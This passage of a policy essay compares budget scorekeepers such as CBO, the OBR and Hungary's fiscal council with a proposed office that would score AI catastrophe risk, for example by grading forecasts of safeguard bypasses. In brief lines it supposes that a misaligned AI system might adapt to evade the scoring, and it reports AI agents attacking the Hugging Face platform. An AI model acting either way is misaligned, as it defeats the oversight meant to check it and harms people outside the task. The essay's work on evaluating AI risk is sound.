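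CBO started publishing its models' code more recently. *A Good Start*, part of a series of critical essays on CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), notes that by late 2025 CBO had posted six models in five years on the code-sharing site GitHub. In February 2026 CBO added code for ten more, including the models it uses for tariffs and the Social Security trust funds. The tariff model is especially welcome after the 2025 error. CBO can't assume a tariff that the administration hasn't announced, but now anyone else can enter one into CBO's model and estimate how much it would raise.

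A lot remains unpublished. The releases in early 2026 include code for the premium growth figures that CBO feeds into its health insurance simulation, for instance, but not for the simulation itself. JCT describes its tax models without publishing their code. There are several reasons:

- Some models run on confidential records, such as tax returns or drug rebates.
- Some of the work concerns proposals that are still confidential.
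- Preparing code for strangers takes time away from scoring bills, and CBO publishes it only "when practicable".
- Some estimates depend on an analyst's judgement about how an agency will act, which no program contains.

Confidentiality is a good reason for CBO to withhold the records but a weaker reason to withhold the code, which it could publish with invented records for testing. People couldn't reproduce a score exactly that way, but they could see how the model treats a hospital or a taxpayer. Publishing the full code would also let bill drafters search for the wording that scores best, although experienced lobbyists can already do a version of this by requesting repeated informal estimates.

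Critics want Congress to require code, data and documentation with every major score, so that outsiders can reproduce it. When members of the House Budget Committee asked CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, in November 2025 why so few models were public, he cited the work of scoring that year's budget bill. This is a fair answer for 2025, but it would be less convincing as a permanent one, because people most want to check CBO's models in the years when it is busiest with a huge bill.

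According to the House Budget Committee, members at the same hearing pressed Swagel on the benefits of an independent audit. CBO already gets outside experts to comment on drafts and has standing panels of economists and health specialists, but it chooses them itself. An audit's independence would also depend on who picked the auditor. Brady describes the House Budget Committee as working in many ways like CBO's board of directors, and a chair who disliked a score could choose an auditor who disliked it too. Britain has a reasonable model. The 2011 Act requires an outside review of the OBR at least every five years, and the OBR's non-executive members appoint the reviewer. Kevin Page, Canada's former budget officer, led the first review, and van Geest led a later one.

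A House bill, H.R. 2666, would have CBO review its estimates of enacted laws. CBO can fairly object that nobody can observe what would have happened without a law, and that detailed tax data takes about two years to arrive. Reviewers could still check the parts of an estimate that can be counted, such as enrolment under the health law. A fixed rule for choosing laws, such as reviewing every law above a certain cost after five years, would prevent both CBO and its critics from picking the examples. NTU's *25 Reforms for Enhancing Transparency and Accountability at the Congressional Budget Office* starts instead by calling on Congress to pass budget laws on schedule so that CBO has complete data.

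### An estimate nobody could rerun

The Council of Economic Advisers, a group of economists in the White House, claimed in 2025 that the President's budget bill would make the economy more than 4% larger within about four years. CBO thought the House version would add about 0.5% on average over ten years. The Council explained its general reasoning and cited published research, but it released no model that outsiders could run. A sceptical reader therefore couldn't find out:

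- whether the total followed from the assumptions
- how far it would fall if companies responded to the tax cuts half as strongly
- how far it would fall if extra government borrowing raised interest rates
- what growth the Council expected in each year

On the last point, CRFB could write only that the Council "appears to predict" a particular path.

The Council's number may still be right, but this left people who doubted it with nothing to dispute except its size and source. CBO did better but was slow. CBO (2026), a long technical paper, explains how the agency estimated the 2025 law's economic effects, with sections on how states would respond and on the uncertainty of the results. It was published more than seven months after the President signed the law, too late for members of Congress to use before voting, though economists can use it to prepare for the next bill.

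A developer's rating of "very low" gives outsiders less than the Council did, since it doesn't even include a number.

### Why nobody can grade a catastrophe score

A fiscal office can compare its forecasts with outcomes within a few years, but an office that scored catastrophic AI risks might never be able to. In the misuse example, the developer put the extra risk of an attack at 1 in 10,000 a year and the office put it at 1 in 500. Ten years without an attack would be 99.9% likely under the developer's estimate and 98% likely under the office's, so that outcome would hardly favour either.

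Each year without an attack shifts the evidence towards the developer's estimate and away from the office's by a factor of about 1.0019, so it would take almost 1,600 such years for the evidence to favour the developer by 20 to 1. A single attack in the first year would favour the office by 20 to 1. If the office published 80 scores like this every year, and each was a separate test of the same disagreement, the wait would fall to about 20 years, which is still far longer than any of the models would be on sale.

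So an AI office would need to earn its reputation on something else. Abaluck would start with more common events, and the office could choose ones directly relevant to its risk scores.

### Grading forecasts of smaller events

Before each major release, the office and the developer could each publish an estimate of the probability that outsiders will demonstrate a way past the model's safeguards within 90 days. A simple way to grade these forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens (0.6 × 0.6) and 0.16 if it doesn't (0.4 × 0.4).

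Suppose there are ten models, and outsiders get past the safeguards of three of them:

| Forecaster | Penalty for each of the three | Penalty for each of the seven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, who says 5% every time | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.27 |
| Office, which says 40% every time | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Someone who says 30% every time | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Someone who says 70% for the three and 10% for the others | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

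The scoring rule rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% gets the best expected score by saying 30%. It also gives by far the best score to the person who could tell which models were vulnerable, which a forecaster who always repeats the average can't do.

Ten results are few, but they are enough to cast serious doubt on the developer. If each model really had a 5% chance of failing, three or more failures in ten would happen only about 1% of the time. (This assumes that the failures are unrelated, which would be wrong if one trick worked on every model.)

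The Brier score is little help in judging catastrophe forecasts. In a year without an attack, a forecast of 1 in 500 gets a penalty of 0.000004 and a forecast of 1 in 10,000 gets almost none. A logarithmic rule, which penalizes a forecast more the smaller the probability it gave to what happened, would separate the two more clearly after an attack, but no rule can get much information from a year without one.

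The factors behind a score are better targets for checking accuracy. The developer in the misuse example expects 2% of attempts to get past its safeguards, and the office expects 10%. Testers who make 200 attempts should succeed about four times if the developer is right and about 20 times if the office is right, so they could probably settle the disagreement in a few weeks. If the office's safeguard estimates had been close for 20 models in a row, it would be reasonable to take its 10% estimate for the next one seriously.

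Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability are easy to grade, and the record so far isn't good. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median AI expert gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the squared-error penalties were about 0.95 and 0.84, out of a maximum of 1. This was only one question, but an office that relied on these forecasters would have underestimated a capability that might matter to its risk scores, and it would have learned of the error within three years.

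Forecasts about incidents are harder to grade, because the number of incidents counted depends on who reports them. When New York's reporting rules take effect in January 2027, the number of known incidents will probably rise even if nothing becomes more dangerous. Some failures also stay hidden. A forecast in early 2026 that Anthropic's bioweapon filters would run on all of its traffic would have seemed right until August, when the company disclosed that some traffic had not been filtered. The office would have to settle the definition of an incident in advance and be willing to regrade old forecasts.

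A forecast may also look too pessimistic if the office gives a model a 40% chance of a safeguard failure and the developer then fixes the weakness, even though the warning was useful. CBO has for decades handled a similar problem by adjusting its projections for laws that Congress passed afterwards. An AI office could likewise forecast what would happen if the safeguards stayed the same, and either exclude models that the developer changed or grade them separately. Developers could exploit this by making a trivial change to every model, so the office would have to decide which changes count.

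None of these substitutes covers the whole chain. The office could show that it judges safeguards well, and perhaps also how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, and still be wrong about how many people will attempt an attack. A good record of predicting release dates would be even weaker evidence that it can forecast catastrophes. I would trust an office with a good record on the factors more than one with no record, but its final figure would still be partly untested.

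### What to publish when the details are dangerous

CBO can post a model's code without the tax records it runs on, and an AI office could make a similar split. It could publish the chain of factors, its estimate and range for each, and the program that combines them, so anyone could change the 10% to 2% and see the risk fall. It could also publish its testing software and harmless practice tasks, and hold back the real tasks and the successful attacks.

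Some forecasts would be dangerous to publish, such as the chance that a particular trick will defeat a particular filter. To prove later that it had made such a forecast, the office could write it in a file and publish only the file's digital fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters a word. Once the developer had fixed the weakness, the office would release the file, and anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint. The file would need to include some random text, because otherwise people could work out a short forecast by trying every likely wording. The office would also have to publish how many sealed forecasts it had made, so that people would notice if it released only the accurate ones.

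For the parts that must stay secret permanently, a second team with security clearance could rerun the analysis from the same evidence and publish its own figure. If the office said 1 in 500 and the second team said 1 in 450, readers would have some reason to trust the hidden steps. If the second team said 1 in 5,000, readers would at least know that the disagreement lay in the secret part of the analysis. The second team should not see the office's figure first, because people tend to reach the result they expect.

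## Political attacks on scorekeepers and how they survive them

Published data and code help people who want to check a score, but politicians who dislike a score often attack the office that produced it instead. CBO and the OBR have both survived such attacks since 2025, with some damage. Hungary's fiscal council lost its staff and most of its funding in 2010.

### CBO and the 2025 budget bill

On 3 June 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called CBO "partisan and political". CBO had already published figures suggesting that the President's bill would add trillions of dollars to deficits, and it released its formal estimate of $2.4 trillion the next day. According to NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a ‘Partisan’ Institution That Can’t Be Trusted*, her evidence was that no CBO employee had donated to a Republican since 2000, while many had donated to Democrats. President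 Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, argued that CBO's past forecasts had been wrong. Trump wrote that CBO had also forecast weak growth in 2017, "and we DOUBLED their numbers". Johnson said CBO always underestimated the growth that tax cuts produce.

Donations are evidence of how some staff vote, and analysts who mostly lean one way could share blind spots about, for example, how tax cuts affect growth. But a bias towards Democrats should show up in CBO's errors, which are better evidence than donations. On the Democrats' 2010 health law, CBO erred the other way and overestimated the cost of the new insurance marketplaces, though one law doesn't settle the question.

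CBO's director was also unlikely to be a Democratic partisan. Phillip Swagel had served in the George W. Bush administration and was a scholar at a conservative think tank when the Republican and Democratic budget chairs announced his appointment, according to Roll Call's *Swagel officially chosen for CBO director, replacing Hall* (2019). A Democratic senator and a Republican Speaker later gave him a second term, according to ExecutiveGov's *Congress Extends Phillip Swagel’s Term as Budget Office Director*.

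Trump's claim of growth at twice CBO's forecasts was wrong. CBO forecast roughly 2%, so growth would have had to reach about 4%, but annual growth in his first term peaked at about 3%. Critics in Congress also complained that CBO had underestimated tax receipts after the 2017 tax cuts. Philip Joyce, a public policy professor whom Econbrowser quotes, replied that the difference was "entirely related to COVID-era inflation", but no one can prove that inflation explains all of it.

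Joyce was more worried that the attacks were coming from inside Congress. The Budget Committees had generally defended CBO against presidents, but in 2025 they gave it little support. At a House Budget Committee oversight hearing on 18 November, the chair, Jodey Arrington, complained that CBO had gone 50 years with only financial audits. Swagel agreed to support a non-financial audit but warned that "the details will matter".

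Representative Blake Moore rightly pointed out that CBO had last updated its baseline on 17 January, before the new tariffs and the tax law, so members were working from projections ten months old. Swagel replied that the budget bill had taken up the time needed for an update, and agreed that more frequent updates would help.

At the hearing, Arrington also had Swagel confirm CBO's finding that the new law would lower health insurance premiums. The House Budget Committee put that exchange first in its published highlights. Its Republican members doubted CBO's work in general but still cited an estimate that helped them.

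CBO responded to the criticism mostly by explaining its work. Swagel met more than a hundred members of Congress in 2025, and the agency published 37 written answers to hearing questions, according to CBO (2026). It didn't soften its projections. Newsmax's *CBO Forecasts Higher Deficits Under Trump* (2026) reports that in February 2026 CBO estimated the law would add $4.7 trillion to deficits over ten years. CBO's growth forecast was still well below the administration's. But it also estimated that Trump's tariffs would reduce deficits by about $3 trillion, which the White House could use.

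CBO's estimate didn't stop the bill, but the agency kept its director after the attacks, and its budget rose by about 7% in 2026. Republicans controlled both chambers, and either one could have dismissed Swagel by resolution, but neither did. They may have felt little need to, because the Senate had avoided CBO's estimate by using its own baseline.

Swagel announced in November 2026 that he would retire when his term ends in January. Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections, so the incoming Democratic budget chairs, Tim Kaine and Brendan Boyle, will vet candidates to replace him, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. If they choose someone Republicans consider partisan, the next accusation of bias will be harder to dismiss.

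### The OBR and the productivity downgrade

After the OBR's forecasts led to welfare cuts in spring 2025, many people blamed the office and the chancellor's fiscal rules. In *Don't blame the OBR for Britain's economic woes* (2025), David Gauke, a former Conservative minister, wrote that most of them were on the left, though Liz Truss was also a critic. He replied that a government can't spend more without taxing more, whoever makes the forecast.

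The argument grew worse that autumn, when the OBR lowered its assumption for productivity growth. It estimated that this change alone would reduce tax receipts in 2029–30 by about £16 billion, more than the government's £9.9 billion of headroom. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the downgrade as a reason for raising taxes.

Labour had grounds to complain about the timing. Tetlow, of the Institute for Government, explains in *A strong OBR is in everyone's interests* that the OBR downgraded its productivity forecast in 2017 and then not again until November 2025, although it was more optimistic than most other forecasters. Its optimism made it easier for the previous Conservative chancellor to cut National Insurance, a payroll tax, before the 2024 election. The OBR said it had wanted to wait until it could judge the underlying trend after the pandemic and the energy crisis. Tetlow adds that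 a further delay would only have made the government's problems worse later.

She also says the Treasury broke with custom before the Budget, when it seemed to treat the OBR's forecasting process as "fair game" in briefings to journalists. Two days after the Budget, the OBR published a letter setting out the forecasts it had sent to the Treasury. The 31 October forecast showed headroom of about £4 billion, because higher wages and prices had offset much of the downgrade. Conservatives accused Reeves of exaggerating the problem.

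After resigning as chair over the leaked forecast, Richard Hughes told a House of Lords committee that the OBR had published the letters to correct a "damaging impression" of its professionalism and integrity, according to City AM's *Former OBR chair takes aim at Rachel Reeves’ fiscal rules*. In a Commons debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister said that the chancellor had agreed to publication, but that it would not become usual practice because the Treasury and the OBR need a private space for discussion. That rule is reasonable, but it works only if neither side briefs journalists.

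The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the OBR on 12 December 2025. One issue was how far ahead the office should forecast. Louise Haigh, a Labour MP and former transport secretary, argued in the New Statesman that five-year forecasts undervalue public investment because its benefits take longer to arrive. According to City AM's *Made to be broken?*, Hughes and his predecessor, Robert Chote, told the committee that politicians could exploit a longer horizon.

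In *Don't shoot the messenger*, published on 23 September 2026, the Treasury Committee rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence, and found that calls for reform often come from people who want more room to spend. It recommended an additional ten-year forecast, which the government could not use to meet its fiscal rules. Ministers could then show the long-term benefits of investment without gaining any headroom from them, which largely answers Hughes and Chote's objection. The committee also wanted Parliament to debate the OBR's 50-year projections.

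The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, denied that the OBR had a "stranglehold" on the Treasury. She said its forecasts matter so much because chancellors choose to run "razor-thin margins". The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* had already rejected the idea that the OBR polices government policy, because the government is free to disagree with the OBR. The Lords committee also wanted the government to keep much larger buffers.

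Dan Davies, a writer on economics, thinks this is too lenient on the OBR (*headroom on the headroom*, 2026). He points out that headroom swings at random, so every six months the result is either a "war chest" or a "black hole". Day-to-day spending is hard to cut quickly, so investment absorbs most of the swings and is constantly stopped and restarted. He concludes that fiscal policy has been much worse since the OBR began work in 2010.

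That conclusion is hard to support, because Brexit, a pandemic and an energy crisis also happened in those years. But his account of the mechanism is convincing, and independence doesn't fix the problem, since even an unbiased forecast changes. Reeves accepted part of the argument when she had the OBR judge her against the fiscal rules only once a year.

### Hungary in 2010

Hungary's parliament created a fiscal council in late 2008, while the country was receiving a rescue loan from the IMF and other lenders. The council's three members had nine-year terms, and its chair, George Kopits, had worked for many years at the IMF. The council's few dozen staff made budget projections and estimated the cost of bills.

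In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won more than two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament. That autumn the country's fiscal council criticised the new government's budget plans. The governing majority cut the council's funding to a token sum, then changed the law to end its members' terms and disband its staff. From 2011 a new council consisted of the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair chosen by the president. The first new chair had been finance minister in an earlier Orbán government, and the head of the audit office had until recently been a Fidesz MP.

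The new council had more formal power than CBO or the OBR. Under the constitution that took effect in 2012, parliament needs the council's consent to pass a budget. But the council had no analysts of its own to produce estimates that contradicted the government's, and it doesn't appear to have ever blocked a budget. A government can make a scoring office ineffective without abolishing it by removing its analysts.

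### Why some offices survive

Joyce argues that each party will need CBO when it is out of power. British politics fits this argument well. A Conservative chancellor declined an OBR forecast in 2022, and three years later Conservatives were using the OBR's figures against Reeves. Labour strengthened the OBR on taking office and within 18 months was briefing against it. Orbán had less reason to think about being in opposition, since his majority was large enough to rewrite the constitution. Joyce's argument better explains why parties don't abolish an office than who defends it during an attack, because the benefit of having the office is years away.

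Dissident members of the governing party can defend a scorekeeper sooner. In June 2025 the Republican senators Rand Paul and Ron Johnson were worried about how much the budget bill would add to the debt, and deficit estimates like CBO's helped their case. The bill eventually passed the House 218 to 214, so Republican leaders could lose few votes from their own members. In Hungary, Orbán could have lost nearly 70 votes and still passed a law. In Britain, however, many of the dissidents were Labour MPs who wanted more spending and attacked the OBR.

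The OBR's best protection was probably the bond market. Tetlow warned that replacing Hughes with somebody compliant could undermine confidence in British fiscal policy. After the mini-budget of 2022, no chancellor wanted to be seen as the next to sideline the OBR. But the threat of market penalties did not protect Hungary's council. Moody's cut the country's debt to "junk" in November 2011, after a year of other disputes over pensions, taxes and the central bank. Investors were reacting to all these disputes at once, so the government had no particular reason to restore Kopits's staff.

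Legal protection explains little about which of these offices survived. Hungary's council members had the longest terms, and a new law ended them. A British government with a majority could repeal the OBR's statute, and CBO's director has little protection. Professional norms don't explain it either, since Kopits and his staff also did the work they were hired to do. Such norms do help, because they leave critics without a real scandal to use. The politicians' own norms matter more, and in 2025 they were weaker than Joyce remembered.

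Routine use may matter as much as any of these. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it. The office's studies were respected, but no bill had to wait for one, so Congress could work as usual after it closed. The Budget Committees, by contrast, need CBO's independent numbers to enforce their own rules, and Britain's chancellor needs the OBR's forecast for every Budget. An office that scored AI risk would cover a subject similar to the Office of Technology Assessment's, so it would need some regular decision to depend on its scores.

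### Who would attack an AI risk score

Developers would have the most obvious motive to attack the office. A company that put a risk at 1 in 10,000 when the office put it at 1 in 500 could say that the office misunderstood its system or used outdated tests, and sometimes it would be right. It could also follow Leavitt in accusing the scorers of bias. Many people qualified to do the work have come from groups that campaign for stricter AI rules or from groups with the same donors, while others hold shares in a competitor. The office could reply with its record on smaller forecasts, such as how often outsiders get past safeguards. It should also hire some people who think the risks are exaggerated, because a staff that all agreed would be a real weakness and easy to attack.

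Governments competing with other countries would make a different complaint, that a high score helps their rivals. Axios reported that in September 2026 President Trump rejected guardrails for AI and wrote that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI on the same day that he and six technology companies signed the accord on outside auditors. He evidently accepts checks that companies adopt voluntarily, but he might object to a public score that embarrassed an American company. The complaint would be hard to refute, because nobody could show afterwards whether a delay caused by a high score had helped China.

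Campaigners would attack the office from the other side. A campaigner who thinks the annual risk is 1 in 20 would see a score of 1 in 500 as 25 times too low, and as an official excuse to release the model. Criticism from both sides can make an office look neutral, as it sometimes has for the OBR, but it is no evidence that the score is right. If the risk really were 1 in 20, the score would be badly wrong even though developers had also objected to it.

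### Who would defend it

Some developers might defend the office. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules that month, Reuters reported. But evaluators who work on terms a company accepts threaten it less than an office whose scores it can't veto. Labour's support for the OBR weakened once the forecasts became inconvenient, and developers' support for a scoring office could weaken in the same way.

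Developers would have a more lasting interest in the office's credibility if its scores were comparable across companies. A company whose risk was scored at 1 in 5,000 when its rivals' was scored at 1 in 500 would want customers and insurers to trust the office. If the office published only its disagreements with each company's own claim, all the companies would have the same reason to attack it.

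Employees are natural allies for a scoring office, since they can tell whether a company's safety claims match what happens inside. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to raise concerns with regulators and the public. NDTV reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. The following month, former employees of AI companies gave evidence to New York's city council. But people who resign soon lose touch with the company's latest models, and many who stay own shares, so employees could support an office in its first big dispute but would be less reliable in later ones.

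Legislators may be the best long-term defenders, because AI safety doesn't yet divide neatly by party. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, co-sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Members like him would use a score against a president of their own party. A law could also require one committee to approve the head of the office and hold hearings on its work. The Treasury Committee has that role for the OBR, and it was among the office's firmest defenders in 2026.

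An AI office would be most vulnerable in its first few years. Hungary's council was less than two years old when the government turned against it, and had no long record for anyone to defend. CBO was about as young in 1977, when it concluded that President Jimmy Carter's energy plan would save less oil than he claimed. This angered many Democrats, who controlled both Congress and the White House, but it helped establish that CBO wasn't working for them. A new AI office would have a similar chance to show its independence the first time it gave a bad score to a developer that had lobbied for its creation.

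## Where the comparison with AI risk breaks down

An AI office could copy CBO's appointments, data rights and published methods and still face problems that CBO doesn't have, because catastrophes differ from budgets in ways that no statute can change. Some of these differences would affect what the office should publish.

### Estimating a rare event instead of a likely amount

In 2025, CBO expected the economy to grow about 1.8% a year, while the President's budget office expected about 3%. But experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred without anyone being dishonest, and the experts have little evidence that could bring those estimates closer together.

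The usual ways of estimating a probability, such as counting past accidents for insurance or calculating an asteroid's path from known physics, don't work well for AI existential risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that past attacks give some basis for estimating the risk of terrorism, but that very few people have died because of AI. A trend fitted to those deaths would probably imply a tiny risk, and it would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call estimates of AI existential risk speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

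Carpenter and colleagues add that analysts can't even list the events that need probabilities. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors can recognize liver damage and count cases. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared definitions and reporting systems that make this possible. AI has nothing similar, and people tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has.

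*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, run between September and November 2025, in which experts from 37 countries estimated the harm from each AI risk in their own field. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They considered one future in which organisations and governments carry on as they are, and another in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds of estimating and revising.

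| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks came out above 10% if nothing changes. With pragmatic efforts, five of those 18 stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

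These figures don't show that a developer's "low" rating is wrong, though the two are hard to reconcile. The experts were judging every AI system over five years and could count a $100 billion loss or the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe, while Anthropic was rating only its own models. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. If one developer's models accounted for a tenth of that risk, and a tenth of the catastrophes involved mass casualties, the chance of its models causing a mass-casualty catastrophe would be about 1 in 2,200 a year, which some people would call low. Because the developer gives no number, nobody can tell whether it disagrees with the experts.

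Many of the study's experts volunteered or were recommended by colleagues, so they may worry more than most. They specialise in AI risk and have no tested record as forecasters. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and they disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes. The published figures are averages, which can hide this disagreement. If 80 experts put a risk at 4% and 20 put it at 90%, the average is 21.2%, although most of the group think the risk is small. Bates similarly complains in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates span orders of magnitude.

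Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But the tournament organisers set the threshold at around 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study, so the different definitions explain some of the gap, though nobody knows how much.

Fiscal offices do sometimes score events that may never happen. In July 2008 Congress was considering letting the Treasury prop up Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. The Congressional Budget Office weighted the possible outcomes by their probabilities and published an expected cost of $25 billion over two years. It put the chance that the Treasury wouldn't use the power at "probably better than 50 percent", HousingWire reported, and the chance of losses above $100 billion at almost 5%. A writer for Time magazine doubted these odds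 and observed that people who wrongly thought they knew the probability of mortgage defaults had helped cause the crisis.

The government took control of both companies less than two months later. They eventually drew about $190 billion from the Treasury, but paid it more than that in dividends over the following decade. A single case can't prove CBO's odds wrong, and whether this was one of the 5% cases depends on whether repayments count. But by publishing the odds, CBO warned Congress that the loss could be at least four times the headline figure, which the $25 billion estimate alone would not have shown.

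Long-run projections have a similar problem. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP and borrows only to pay interest. If interest rates exceed growth by one percentage point, the debt reaches about 165% of GDP after 50 years. If growth exceeds interest rates by one point, it falls to about 60%. Fiscal offices publish such figures as projections and show how the results change under other assumptions. The OBR also certifies costings that it marks as highly uncertain.

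Even so, CBO had balance sheets and decades of mortgage data in 2008, and the two debt projections differ by a factor of less than three. The objection is strongest against a single probability for loss of control and weaker against estimates of how many attempts get past a model's safeguards, which an office can test. It also applies to the developer, because if nobody can support 1 in 500, nobody can support "very low" either. The company will still have to decide whether to release the model.

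### Errors that nobody can correct next year

A budget forecast that is too high one year and too low the next does limited damage because Congress can change taxes or spending in between, so CBO can aim for the middle of the range of possible outcomes. An AI catastrophe may leave no chance to correct the error, so an estimate of the risk that is ten times too low does far more harm than one that is ten times too high.

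Suppose releasing a model would bring society $20 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The evidence can't show whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and the two seem equally likely. A thorough set of tests would settle the question for $2 billion.

| Decision | If the chance is 1 in 10,000 | If the chance is 1 in 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
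| Release now | Gain $19 billion | Lose $80 billion | Lose $30.5 billion |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test first, and release only if the chance is 1 in 10,000 | Gain $17 billion | Lose $2 billion | Gain $7.5 billion |

If the office published a middle figure of 1 in 1,000, immediate release would look sensible, because the expected harm would be only $10 billion. The average chance is about 1 in 200, which leads to the opposite conclusion. The office would be most useful if it reported that the evidence fits two very different risks and that a particular test would tell them apart.

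CBO has also found ways to account for the risk of large losses. According to Barr (2010), it cut its projection of what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would cost over the next decade from $64 billion in January to $53 billion in August. In September it published a figure of $97 billion, which included the cost to taxpayers of bearing the risk that defaults would soar again. An AI office could publish both an expected loss and a higher figure that reflects how much people would pay to avoid the worst outcomes.

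The argument from irreversibility can also go too far, because it would justify a ban on even a one-in-a-trillion chance if the imagined harm were large enough. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a frightening scenario shouldn't automatically lead to the most restrictive response. The probability therefore still matters, but AI risk scorers shouldn't copy CBO's habit of publishing one central figure. The case for caution is also weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it after a warning.

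### Private firms in several countries

CBO and the OBR score governments, whose voters pay for a bad budget and can remove the people who wrote it. An AI company's customers can leave, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not customers, and many live in countries where the company has no office. The Delphi experts judged users and the wider public most vulnerable to AI risks, and said developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them.

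The fact that AI developers are private companies is a weak objection to the comparison, because public bodies judge private claims in other fields. Drug regulators review companies' own trials, and nuclear regulators review operators' safety analyses. Voters can also hold a government responsible for letting a company release a dangerous product. Developers' private status mainly means that the office needs legal powers over them.

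The objection about several countries is harder to answer. Suppose five developers each add a risk of 0.2% a year, about 1% in total, and three of them are within the office's reach. If its scores persuaded all three to halve their risk, the total would fall only to 0.7%. It would fall less if customers moved to the other two. A country can set conditions for any company that sells there, as the EU does, but that won't stop people elsewhere from using a model or downloading its weights.

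Some of the risks that worried the Delphi experts also aren't caused by any one developer. Competition can push every company to release models too early, and power can become concentrated even if each model passes its tests. Inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm, were among the five risks that stayed above 10% with pragmatic efforts. An office that scored only companies' claims would miss all of these. The OBR checks whether its individual costings add up to a plausible total, and an AI office would need to report regularly on the whole industry to do the same.

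### A model that keeps changing

A bill's text stays fixed unless legislators vote to change it, but a developer can update an AI model, connect it to new tools, or remove a filter without anyone's approval. Customers can also find uses that nobody tested. Attackers and defenders adapt, and a misaligned AI system might even adapt to the scoring. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that such a system could favour harms that people haven't imagined or prepared for, so the office might have to keep some of its scenarios private.

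However, a law can change in practice after it passes. When the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) scored the 2008 bill, it was estimating the cost of a temporary power that the Treasury might not use. After the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, CBO concluded that they had effectively become part of the government and included their costs in its baseline. Congress hadn't rewritten the law, but the Treasury's use of it had changed what CBO needed to estimate.

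An AI office could score a particular version of a model with specified tools, safeguards and users, much as aviation regulators certify an aircraft design and require approval for major changes. The difficulty is deciding which changes are major. If a developer updates a model every two weeks and each update raises the risk by 3%, no single update looks important, but the risk more than doubles in a year. The office should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully scored, rather than the version before it.

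This answers most of the objection for changes the developer makes, but less of it for new uses, which the office may learn about only after somebody has tried them. A bill's score can also go out of date this way, but that usually takes years.

### A number that becomes a licence to release

A precise figure can reassure people more than the evidence justifies. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave the US nuclear industry such a figure, and its executive summary compared the risk of death from a hundred reactors with the risk from meteorites. A 1978 review found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down.

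The study's details proved more accurate than its headline finding. It identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important causes of accidents, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. An AI office should therefore give its estimates of the separate factors at least as much prominence as the final probability.

Numbers can also cause unjustified alarm. If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 85%. Readers could easily apply this calculation to the Delphi results, but the researchers warn against it because they never asked the experts about the combined chance and the risks are probably linked.

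The main reply is that companies already release models based on risk assessments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes this point and calls for research on quantitative methods, partly because better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. A developer that rates its model's risk "very low" also reassures people, and that rating is harder to dispute than a numerical estimate.

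Developers could still treat a score as a licence. If a law set the limit at 1 in 1,000, they would describe any model that scored 1 in 1,100 as officially safe. The office can publish its range and refuse to use the word "safe", but it can't control what developers say. Elected politicians should set any limit, as the Treasury sets the fiscal rules that the OBR measures against.

### Other designs

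Because of these objections, people have considered bodies that work differently from CBO. In the table, 1 in 500 is the office's score from the misuse example, and the other probabilities are invented for comparison.

| Design | What readers would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One scoring office | 1 in 500, with a range | Its blind spots affect every score |
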